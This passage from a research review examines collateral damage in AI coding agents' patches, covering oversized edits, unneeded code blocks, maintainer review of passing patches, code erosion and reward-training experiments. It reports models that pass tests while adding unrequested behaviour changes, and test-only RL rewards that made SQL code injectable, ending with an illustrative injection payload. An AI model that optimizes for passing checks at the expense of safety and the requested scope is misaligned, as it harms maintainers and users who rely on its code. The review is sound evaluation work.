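Overall, about one passing repair in five changed an output or side effect. The share rises steeply as repairs get larger and then levels off, so a moderately oversized repair is nearly as likely to change what the function does as a complete rewrite. A penalty aimed only at very large edits would therefore miss most of these changes. However, the label for these changes is the least reliable of the five. Five models that labelled the same 500 repairs agreed only moderately on it. A changed output can also be harmless if nothing depends on it.

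The type of bug gives a clue to why models add so much, which the labels don't show. Errors in the bounds of a slice, a piece cut out of a list, led to the largest excess (0.353). Models repaired these errors more often than the other types that Zhu and colleagues list as prone to over-editing, so difficulty doesn't explain the large edits. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models treat a wrong bound as a sign of missing checks or unsafe indexing, and so rewrite more than the one wrong number.

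The wording of the request probably contributed too. It ended with "Fix and complete my function", and a model could reasonably take "complete" as an invitation to add things. The excess fell when the researchers also asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. It was also lower in a small model trained with a reward that counted edit size than in one trained on correctness alone. The study compares models with the smallest possible fix but not with developers, who might also have added a check or two if given the same request.

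### Why agents' patches look twice as long

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared patches from 28 repair systems with developers' patches for the real projects in SWE-bench Verified. For the median system, successful patches changed 122% more lines than the developers' patches and produced code with 44% higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents' patches are consistently longer, and warns that they can be "bloated and hard to verify".

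Goel and colleagues found almost the same ratio with newer models. They examined patches that 18 models wrote in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer did, but leaving out the tests that the agents wrote removes most of the difference.

| Lines compared | Median model, relative to the developer |
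|---|---|
| All changed lines | 2.33 |
| Lines outside test files | 1.09 |
| Lines of code only | 0.86 |

The first row compares agents' whole patches with only part of what developers changed. SWE-bench stores each developer's fix and tests separately, and Goel and colleagues used the fix alone. Every developer in the benchmark also changed tests, so an agent that wrote exactly the same fix and tests as the developer would appear to have over-edited. The figure from Luo and colleagues probably has the same flaw, since it uses the same stored fixes.

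Extra tests can also be useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' added tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing regression tests in the same files and 77.1% for the task tests. Tests that catch bugs are a poor example of harm, even if a maintainer may not want all of them.

### Undoing a patch block by block

Goel and colleagues tested which parts of a patch were necessary, since its length doesn't show this. They first replayed the agent's edits on the original files and recorded the step at which the agent wrote each line. They then divided the final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines and undid them one at a time, counting a block as needed if a task test then failed. Finally, a language model labelled the step at which the agent wrote the block, for example as debugging or part of the fix.

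An invented bug illustrates the method. A function called parse_date raises an error when given an empty string, although it should return nothing. An agent submits a patch with four blocks.

| Block | Written while | Tests after undoing it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the input's type | Debugging | Pass | Unneeded |
| Return nothing for an empty text | Fixing | Fail | Needed |
| New name for a variable | Revising the fix | Pass | Unneeded |
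| Line that writes to a log | Debugging | Pass | Unneeded |

One block in four is needed, so the patch scores 0.25. A patch from which no single block can go scores 1.

The study covers 7,660 passing patches, of which 6,728 solve SWE-bench Verified tasks. The other 932 solve tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer assignments in five programming languages that is unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name. Goel and colleagues score code separately because SWE-bench restores the test files before grading, which makes it impossible to determine whether a patch needed its new tests. Of the SWE-bench Verified edits that were unneeded or could not be graded this way, 61% were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation and 5% comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, where the tasks ask for whole features, 58% were code.

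On average, 11% of the code blocks in a SWE-bench Verified patch were unneeded. This average is low partly because more than half of the patches have just one code block, which always counts as needed. Of the blocks in all patches combined, about 26% were unneeded. The average counts every patch equally, while the combined figure gives more weight to a few sprawling patches that contribute many of the blocks.

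Most of the unneeded blocks change how the code behaves, so a reviewer can't skip them as clutter. Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code, and ran them with and without each unneeded block. The block made a difference in 89% of cases, for instance by raising an error on a similar input or suppressing one. The other 11% had no effect, such as a check that repeats an earlier one.

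### Whether developers write less unneeded code

Developers also write code that no task test requires. When Goel and colleagues undid developers' patches block by block in the same way, the tests still passed for 434 of 1,317 code blocks (33%). The average developer patch scored 0.864, slightly below the agents' 0.887. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, three versions of Gemini Flash left significantly more, and the other four did not clearly differ. On DeepSWE, agents scored 0.797 and developers 0.785.

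A block that the task tests don't check may still matter, so the researchers added a stricter check. They also ran each script on a third version of the project, with the developer's patch applied. If that version behaved like the one with the agent's full patch, the researchers counted the block as needed, because it does something the developer also wanted.

| The developer's version behaves like | Share of agents' unneeded blocks | Verdict under the stricter check |
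|---|---|---|
| The agent's full patch | 35.5% | Needed |
| The agent's patch without the block | 44.6% | Unneeded, an unrequested change |
| Sometimes one and sometimes the other, or neither | 8.5% | Unneeded |
| Both, since the block has no visible effect | 11.5% | Unneeded |

With this check, agents rise to 0.925 and developers to 0.970, so agents go from leading by 2.3 percentage points to trailing by 4.5.

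The choice of standard explains much of the reversal. Each developer's block is compared with the patch it came from. If undoing the block changes anything, the block counts as needed, because the developer's full patch automatically matches the standard. The check therefore reclassified 84% of the developers' unneeded blocks but only 35% of the agents'. Under this method, a developer's block can count as useless code but never as an unrequested change.

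The researchers also tried a more lenient rule that counts a block as needed if it changes behaviour in any way. The developers' score is the same under both rules, because the rules are identical for them.

| A block counts as needed if undoing it | Agents | Developers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a task test | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| Fails a task test or changes any behaviour | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |
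| Fails a task test or loses behaviour that the developer's patch also has | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |

If the stricter check had reclassified developers' blocks at the agents' rate, the deficit would have disappeared. By a rough calculation, about 21% of all the developers' blocks would have remained unneeded, compared with 18% of the agents' blocks. The true rate for developers is unknown, and measuring it would require a second developer's patch for each task.

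The task tests are also biased, probably in the agents' favour. A developer's pull request often contains related improvements that the issue doesn't mention. This code fails the necessity test even though the project wanted it, and an agent that sees only the issue has no reason to write it. This evidence doesn't show whether agents as a group write more or less unneeded code than developers.

The models differ far more clearly from one another. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks in the same agent program, but Sonnet 5 left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23. The issues were equally vague for both, and both had the same tools, so most of this gap must come from the models. It could reflect different rewards in RL or different material in earlier training.

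### Where the unneeded code comes from

An agent that tries several ideas may not remove the ones that failed. In *TRIM*, Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026) attribute the length of agents' patches to this. In their main example, SWE-agent repaired a memory leak in the Linux kernel after three rounds of editing and testing. Its patch changed 21 lines, but the repair needed only three. The rest were left over from earlier attempts or added unnecessarily in the final round. Mathai and colleagues write that the agent had no incentive to remove them once the repair worked.

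One tool removes an agent's edits as long as the agent's own tests still pass. It tries whole rounds of editing first, then files, then single edits. On kernel repairs, it shortened the patches of four agent programs by 17.9–32.9% on average. Removing whole rounds alone shortened them by 5.6–17.4%, so abandoned attempts can account for at most a third to two-thirds of the removable code, depending on the program. The rest was in the same round as an edit the repair needed. The only test in this experiment was the script that had triggered the crash, so the tool may also have removed code that mattered.

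Goel and colleagues found that only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks agents wrote on SWE-bench Verified (3.9%) were left over from debugging. Agents wrote 83% of the blocks while applying what they considered their solution and 11% while revising it. Code from revisions was only slightly more likely to be unneeded than code from the original fix (29% against 25%). No person checked the labels, but a second language model agreed with 84.4% of a large sample.

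The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If an agent writes a fix, sees it fail and leaves it in place while writing another, Mathai and colleagues would call the first fix a leftover. Goel and colleagues would probably label it part of the fix, since the agent meant it as a solution. But only a tenth of the code blocks in Goel and colleagues' study came from revisions, which suggests that the newer models they tested seldom needed a second attempt. Leftovers probably matter more when the task is hard for the model, as kernel repair was for the older agents that Mathai and colleagues studied.

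### Attempts to clean up patches

The task tests aren't available in ordinary use, so Goel and colleagues tried three ways of removing unneeded code without them.

The simplest remedy, stopping the agent once its own tests pass, removes few unneeded edits. In 4,860 of the 6,728 attempts, the agent got all its own tests to pass, and in 3,035 of these it kept editing. The patch from the point when the tests first passed still solved the task in 97.3% of cases, but stopping there only cut the number of code blocks from 7,419 to 7,269 and raised the share of needed ones from 70% to 71%. Agents that kept going mostly added tests and documentation, or made changes that cancelled out.

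This bears on selection while working, the idea that damage comes from trying patches until one passes. Nearly all the unneeded code was already there at the first success, so stopping then would have removed little of it. Retries before that point could have left some behind, though the small share from revisions suggests that they didn't leave much. Luo and colleagues associate larger patches with systems that refine their work repeatedly, but their 28 systems differ in other respects too, whereas the newer experiment follows the same patch through time. Selection therefore looks like a minor cause of unneeded code in current agents. It could still cause other kinds of damage, because a harmful edit can be the one that makes the tests pass.

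A second approach was to show each model its own patch and ask it to justify every block. The models withdrew 9% of the code blocks. By the stricter check, 65.7% of the withdrawn blocks were unneeded, but the models withdrew only 35.5% of all the unneeded code. They withdrew 40.5% of the changes that the developer's version lacked, compared with 14.7% of the untested code that matched the developer's behaviour.

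The models could identify about a third of the unneeded code as unnecessary, but had submitted it anyway. Agents also recognised many of their own security flaws, and a failure to review their work may explain both problems. The models defended the other two-thirds, perhaps because they had judged it useful. That would fit a learned habit of defensive programming better than carelessness, but a model that has to justify its own work may produce a reason whether or not it had one.

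The third approach removed a block whenever the agent's own tests and the project's regression tests still passed without it. It could be run on only 2,495 patches, because the others had no usable test command or gave unstable results. On these, it found 67.3% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and only 89.1% of the patches still solved their tasks afterwards. Most of the wrongly removed blocks implemented behaviour that neither set of tests covered. A combined reward that penalized every block the available tests don't require would likewise teach a model to leave out necessary code that the tests don't cover.

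Asking another agent to shorten the patch was also unreliable. Mathai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash up to six hours per patch and access to the tests. Depending on the set-up, between 3.8% and 44.9% of the patches it produced were invalid, for example because the bug had come back or the patch had become longer.

### Edits elsewhere in the project

None of these studies directly counts edits to unrelated files. The functions Zhu and colleagues used stand alone, so there was nothing else to edit. Mathai and colleagues describe a SymPy task in which SWE-agent changed three files when the fix needed only one line in one of them. They don't report how often this happens.

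The closest measurement comes from Goel and colleagues, who checked whether each code block lay inside a function that the developer had also changed. Of 14,591 blocks, 2,607 (18%) lay outside all such functions. More than a third of these were needed to pass the tests, usually a sign that the agent had solved the problem in a different place. The other 1,600 or so, 11% of all blocks, were not needed. Many of them may still be in the right file, for example as a new helper function next to the fix, so the share in unrelated files is probably well below 11%.

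The block method can also miss damage in the same block as the fix. The unsafe patch for "notes.txt" deletes the file-name check in a single block. Undoing that block stops "notes.txt" from opening, so a test fails. The block therefore counts as needed, and the patch gets a perfect score even though it exposes the password file.

Unneeded code can go uncounted in the same way. Goel and colleagues merge blocks that have only one unchanged line between them. In the version of the safe patch that returns empty text when a file is missing, one unchanged line separates the corrected check from the fallback, so the two become one block. The tests fail without the corrected check, so the whole block counts as needed, including the fallback. A similar error occurs when an agent adds a helper function and one unnecessary call to it. Undoing the helper alone makes the call crash, so the helper counts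 as needed even though the patch would work without either. The method may overstate the amount of unneeded code where test coverage is low, but in small patches like these it can miss the harmful part entirely.

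## Whether maintainers would accept the code and can live with it

Maintainers reviewing a patch can object to faults that tests and line counts miss. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers would have merged well under half of the patches that had passed the tests.

### Blind reviews of passing patches

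METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, about a fifth of the benchmark. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 passing patches. The other 31 appear to be failing patches that METR included to check whether the tests rejected valid work, which they did on only one of 27 tasks.

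The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects as the code stood at the time of each issue. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or an agent had written it, though they may have been able to tell from the style of some patches. METR also deleted leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, both of which favoured the agents.

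Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 developer-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. On average, they rated the patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections concerned finishing touches. METR divides each model's merge rate by this 68% developer baseline, so a model gets an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers would merge its patches for 34% of the tasks.

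The average test score was 24.2 percentage points above the adjusted merge rate and 34.9 points above the unadjusted rate. These two gaps imply the following averages.

| | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a patch that passes the tests | 57.6% | 100% |
| Tasks with a patch that maintainers would merge | 22.7% | 68% |
| The same, divided by 0.68 | 33.4% | 100% |
| Passing patches that maintainers would merge | 39% | 68% |

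The last row is the most useful for measuring collateral damage because it excludes patches that fail their tests. Maintainers wanted changes to about 61% of the agents' passing patches and 32% of the developers', a difference of 29 percentage points.

The baseline is imprecise because it comes from 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put METR's adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project: it was 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the pytest gap may reflect that person's standards as much as the code.

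### Why maintainers rejected the patches

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason, and only some of the reasons describe collateral damage.

| Main reason | Meaning | Collateral damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or the solution has bugs | Mostly not, since the task is unfinished |
| Breaks other code | The patch causes breakage elsewhere | Yes |
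| Code quality | The code is verbose or ignores the project's standards | Yes, if it makes later work harder |
| Other | The maintainer gave no reason | Unknown |

Each patch counts under only one reason, so a patch that fails to fix the bug and also clutters the code may appear only as a failed fix.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't do what the issue asked. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote a patch whose only fault was poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality.

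GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models, although it had almost as many passing patches as Sonnet 4.5 (61 against 63). Models that are about equally good at passing tests can therefore differ greatly in code quality, as they can in unneeded edits.

The 29-point difference overestimates the extra collateral damage that maintainers notice, because it includes failed fixes. It leaves out any damage they overlooked, such as a well-hidden security hole.

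### First drafts against finished work

METR's most important caveat is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. The 47 patches in the baseline were the merged versions, so they already included any revisions. A fairer comparison would use developers' first drafts, which METR didn't have. METR expects better prompts could resolve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim the agents are incapable of passing review.

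METR also found that the adjusted gap grew by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), but it calls this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at their release, the gap grew by 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), and in scikit-learn it narrowed.

Even a real increase in the gap wouldn't show that newer models write worse patches. If maintainers always accepted the same share of passing patches, the adjusted gap would be about 42% of the test score. The weakest and strongest models in the study pass roughly 32% and 66% of tasks, so the gap would still grow from 13 to 28 points.

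METR's smaller study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from August 2025, suggests that code that passes tests needs more further work when the task is larger. Its 18 issues came from projects with strict standards, and the developers' own changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The model passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts, but METR's staff graded 15 patches and judged none of them ready to merge. They estimated that the four patches that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of work each on average, about a third of the time a maintainer typically took to do the whole task. All four lacked adequate tests, and one didn't correctly do what the issue asked. The reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects, and they knew that an agent had written the code.

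### Agents that extend their own code

Some faults are too small to justify rejecting a patch but make a program hard to change once they accumulate. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies this by having agents build programs in stages, across 36 problems and 196 stages. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files, and later stages add other programming languages, more flexible search patterns and automatic corrections. An agent that ties all its code to Python at the start has to rewrite much of it later. At each stage the agent starts a new conversation with its existing code and the new stage's description, and it never sees the tests.

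The first of their two quality measures, structural erosion, is high when a program's complexity sits in a few large functions. Each function f gets a mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines in f)

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that belongs to functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a CC of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 12 each, so erosion is 200/320, or 0.63. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

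Across 15 models, erosion rose over the stages in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average program went from 3.6 highly complex functions to 23.7. In one of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the agent repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing one helper function for all of them.

Orlanski and colleagues compare the agents' programs with 473 Python projects on GitHub.

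| | Agents | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The gap in levels is large, but the GitHub projects aren't a true developer baseline, because nobody asked developers to solve the same 36 problems. The projects are mostly established programs, while the agents started from scratch. The last row is an even weaker comparison, because each step is a whole new feature for an agent but the interval between two randomly chosen commits for a project.

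Most of the agents' code also failed its tests, and the quality scores include that code. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at only 14.8% of stages, or 28.1% without the tests from earlier stages. So at about 13% of stages, the new feature worked but something from an earlier stage didn't, though the fault may have been there already. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how agents structure code than of how much harm passing patches do.

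### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, looked for the same accumulation in real projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They identified 806 GitHub projects that added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025, and used the file's date as the adoption date. They compared these with 1,380 projects that had no such file but had the same main language and similar recent activity.

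The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the adopters with the change in the comparison projects. Suppose warnings rose by 50% in the adopters and by 15% in the comparison projects over the same months. The estimated effect of adoption would then be an increase of about 30% (1.50/1.15 ≈ 1.30). This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without adoption. He and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' trends before adoption, which makes that assumption more plausible.

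| Outcome | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Warnings from a code scanner | +30.3% |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% |

Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow, and it rises with nested branches and loops. The increase in lines added came almost entirely in the first two months, but the increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

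Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. In a second analysis that held project size constant, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. That 9% is a better estimate of how the code itself changed than the headline figure, which is far larger.

He and colleagues couldn't see how much of the code Cursor wrote, and some comparison projects probably used other AI tools. The effects were stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits, which supports the view that Cursor caused them. The researchers suggest that models may write opaque code because their training puts passing tests ahead of readability. They couldn't test this with their data, because the projects used a mixture of models and the researchers had no information about the rewards used to train them.

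### Whether warnings and complexity predict later cost

A warning matters only if the code it marks later slows somebody down. He and colleagues counted warnings with SonarQube, a widely used scanner with a poor record. According to *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024), earlier evaluations found that the number of SonarQube warnings in a file did not correlate with the time developers took to fix issues. In a comparison with manual judgements, only 18% of its warnings were correct.

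Cognitive complexity has better support. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) pooled about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code from earlier studies. Code with higher scores tended to take longer to read and to be rated less clear. But the pieces were short extracts, and the result doesn't show how much a 9% rise across a whole project would affect maintainers.

He and colleagues tried to estimate how much complexity hinders later development from the amount of code that projects went on to add. Their coefficients imply that when a project's complexity doubles, it adds about 39% fewer lines in the following month. (Their text gives 64.5%, which doesn't match the coefficients.) Lines added are a weak measure of this effect, however, because a project may also add less code when the program is nearly finished or its developers have lost interest.

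Static measures also become less useful when an agent works to improve its scores on them. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, models revised their code in response to issues flagged by a scanner. The scanner then found fewer issues, but a language model judge rated the revised code below code that the same models had produced by sampling several answers and keeping the best.

### The cost to the next agent

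A more direct method is to give an agent the same task on two versions of a project, one containing developers' code and one containing an agent's. Patel, Hou and colleagues did this with tasks from four benchmarks in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026). For each task, they emptied the functions that the task would change and had an agent write them again. They kept the rewritten code only if it passed the project's existing tests and didn't already solve the task. An agent then attempted the task on both the rewritten version and the developers' version.

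Agents did worse when they started from agent-written code than from the developers' code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The average drop across the four models was 3.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, and the largest single drop was 13.1 points. In 454 cases only one of the two attempts succeeded, and in 292 of these it was the attempt that started from the developers' code.

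The odds that only the attempt on the developers' code would succeed were 1.83 times as high when the agent had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors. Typical examples are a new check that raises an error and a fallback that silently returns an empty value, like the one that hides a missing file in "uploads". Such additions can pass every current test and still get in the way of a later change. A language model traced the failing test to them in about a fifth of the failures it examined, so they account for only part of the loss. Differences in complexity and length between the two starting versions did not predict which attempt would succeed.

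Pan and colleagues ran a similar comparison over sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects, with five agent programs and two models. For the second and third tasks, each agent started once from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own patches. The gap was 14.0 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass.

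| State of the agent's own code at the start | Cases | Both new and earlier tests pass, from developers' code | The same, from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Almost all of the loss comes from the first row, where the agent's earlier work had failed. Only the second row covers patches that passed their tests, and there the agents did no worse on their own code. Pan and colleagues also compared six properties of the earlier patches, including size and complexity, and none predicted when the agent's code would hinder the next task.

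One of their examples shows how hard it is to attribute a later failure. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developer defined replacements for some old names once for the whole file, while the agent corrected only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project relied on the developer's definitions, so it crashed in the agent's version. Pan and colleagues blame the agent's narrow fix. But developers working with the agent's version would have noticed that the names didn't exist and written the new code differently.

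The two experiments' results for code that passes tests differ, though less than they seem to. When Pan and colleagues counted only whether the new task succeeded and left out tasks that the earlier work had already solved, the difference was −1.1 points (95% confidence interval −3.8 to +1.6). That interval just includes a loss as large as the average on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench tasks may also exaggerate the loss, because a model that remembers the developer's fix from its training data can apply it more easily to the developer's code. Agent code that passes tests therefore probably lowers the next agent's success rate by no more than a few points.

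### The cost to human developers

People may struggle with code that an agent finds easy to work with, so we need to test separately how well people can maintain it. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. The researchers then gave each developer in a second group one of these solutions, chosen at random, to extend without AI.

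Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, against 173 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so AI-assisted code could still slow later developers moderately. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second stage submitted a valid solution, which also weakens the comparison. More importantly, the experiment took place in late 2024, and no participant handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. Developers guided and checked the AI-assisted code, so it is likely to be better than code an agent wrote alone.

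*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that, after merging, projects changed agent-written files less often than human-written ones, and that people made about 83% of the changes to the agent-written files. The less frequent changes might mean that the agents' code was sound, but the paper notes that few people may have used it, or that developers may have found it hard to understand.

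Other studies reach different conclusions, and much of the disagreement comes from their methods. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and analysed them in 88 ways. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to stay unchanged for longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works by itself, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that developers changed its code sooner. But those analyses treated every line as independent evidence, even though one commit often changes many lines at once. After the researchers corrected for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

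Bug fixes would be a clearer sign of problems than changes in general. Rahman and colleagues report that Xia and Miller studied 182 projects and found that agents' code needed corrections at about 1.5 times the rate of human code, although developers changed or removed both about equally often. But when Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result for corrections depended on how they identified bug fixes.

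## What changes when only the training reward is changed

Researchers can isolate the effect of the reward by training several copies of one model on the same tasks with different rewards, then grading the copies and the original model. Comparing finished coding models can't isolate it, because they also differ in size, training data and workflow.

### Why the starting model matters

Adding a security scan to the reward can remove security holes that training on tests alone did not cause. A drop in holes under the combined reward is therefore only weak evidence by itself that training on tests alone caused them. The invented figures below show the share of working programs with a security hole in three possible cases.

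| Effect of training on tests alone | Untrained model | Test-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds holes | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Leaves holes unchanged | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Removes some holes | 40% | 25% | 10% |

The combined reward gives much better results in every row, but the first row is the only one where the test-only reward caused any of the damage. The rows differ in the untrained model's result.

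RL on an odd set of tasks might make a model's code worse whatever the reward, which could also explain a rise in damage above the untrained model's level. The combined-reward copy partly tests this because it trained on the same tasks with the same algorithm. If its code did not get worse, the training process alone is an unlikely cause, although the scan could have missed some harm.

### Training on tests, scans or both

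Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, ran this experiment with three sizes of an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct (0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters). Their test reward f is the fraction of unit tests that a program passes. Their quality reward q is 1 if an automatic code checker finds no flaw and 0 if it finds any. The combined reward, which they call REAL, is

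r = αq + (1 − α)f

where α sets the weight of quality. A program that can't run gets −1. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which resembles GRPO but uses a second neural network to predict the expected reward, where GRPO takes the average of a group of attempts.

They trained and tested the models on three sets of tasks. The SQL set has 85 test tasks that call for database queries, where the risk is SQL injection. The broader security set has 164 test tasks covering 17 types of weakness. The maintainability set has 519 programming problems, and the tool MyPy checks the solutions for missing or inconsistent type annotations. These annotations specify what kind of data a Python function takes and returns.

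The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | SQL: tests passed | SQL: no flaw found | Broader security: tests passed | Broader security: no flaw found | Maintainability: tests passed | Maintainability: no flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 65% | 88% | 30% | 39% | 59% | 16% |
| Tests only | 87% | 6% | 78% | 35% | 67% | 15% |
| Quality only | 64% | 100% | 34% | 84% | 56% | 94% |
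| Combined | 86% | 100% | 76% | 83% | 67% | 92% |

On the SQL tasks, training on tests alone made a mostly safe model almost entirely unsafe. Training on the combined reward gave nearly the same pass rate with no detected flaws, so the model did not have to become less safe to write working code.

The "no flaw found" columns include programs that fail their tests, and a broken program can look clean because it does little. Collateral damage concerns programs that pass, and the counts for those programs can be calculated from the published percentages and the size of each test set.

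| Tasks | Model size | Working programs with no flaw: untrained | Tests only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 0.5B | 17 of 35 (49%) | 2 of 66 (3%) | 59 of 65 (91%) |
| SQL | 3B | 23 of 51 (45%) | 5 of 73 (7%) | 72 of 72 (100%) |
| SQL | 7B | 50 of 55 (91%) | 3 of 74 (4%) | 73 of 73 (100%) |
| Broader security | 0.5B | 6 of 21 (29%) | 14 of 120 (12%) | 65 of 96 (68%) |
| Broader security | 3B | 18 of 46 (39%) | 34 of 126 (27%) | 99 of 121 (82%) |
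| Broader security | 7B | 18 of 49 (37%) | 47 of 128 (37%) | 101 of 124 (81%) |
| Maintainability | 0.5B | 26 of 102 (25%) | 39 of 130 (30%) | 151 of 159 (95%) |
| Maintainability | 3B | 51 of 259 (20%) | 59 of 291 (20%) | 272 of 288 (94%) |
| Maintainability | 7B | 56 of 306 (18%) | 63 of 346 (18%) | 322 of 346 (93%) |

A trained model solves more tasks than an untrained one, so each row compares partly different tasks, but this can't explain the SQL result. Before training, the 7B model wrote working code with no detected flaw for 50 of the 85 tasks, and afterwards for only 3. Its code worked on 74 tasks after training, so at most 11 of the original 50 stopped working. So on at least 36 tasks, the model went from writing working code with no detected flaw to writing working code with one.

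The broader security results are less clear. For the smallest model, the share of all its programs with no detected flaw fell from 36% to 14%, a drop too large to be explained by chance in which test tasks were chosen. For the 7B model, it fell from 39% to 35%, or seven programs out of 164, which chance could easily produce. Among the 7B model's working programs, the share with no detected flaw did not change. Test-only training raised the number of working programs with no detected flaw from 18 to 47 and the number with a flaw from 31 to 81. A user who accepts every program that passes would end up with more insecure code, but only because more programs pass.

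Yao and colleagues report one score for each model and reward, so their results don't show how much scores would vary between training runs. The SQL result is the least likely to be due to that variation, because all three models ended between 3% and 7% after starting at 45%, 49% and 91%.

### Why SQL safety collapsed and type annotations did not

The indifference argument predicts the maintainability result. Python ignores type annotations when it runs a program, so leaving one out can't change the reward. The share of working programs that satisfied MyPy stayed at about 20% in the two larger models and rose slightly in the smallest. Annotations also take extra text to write, so the effort argument might predict a decline. The share didn't decline, but this reward included no penalty for length.

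The SQL result must come from the correlation mechanism, in which unsafe queries earn more reward than safe ones. Indifference can't explain it, because if training had only removed failing programs and kept the passing ones in their old proportions, about 91% of the 7B model's working code would still have been safe.

In an invented example, a program asks the user for a price limit and lists the cities where the average room costs less. It can build the query in two ways.

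```python
limit = input()

# Unsafe: pastes the user's text into the query
cur.execute("SELECT city FROM rooms GROUP BY city "
            "HAVING AVG(price) < " + limit)

# Safe: sends the user's text separately
cur.execute("SELECT city FROM rooms GROUP BY city "
            "HAVING AVG(price) < ?", (limit,))
```

If the user types 100, the unsafe query works, but the safe one returns every city because it compares a number with text, and the database SQLite ranks all numbers below all text. To pass the test, the safe version must first convert the input with `float(limit)`. The unsafe version passes without this step, but an attacker can type `0 UNION SELECT password FROM users` and get a list of passwords.

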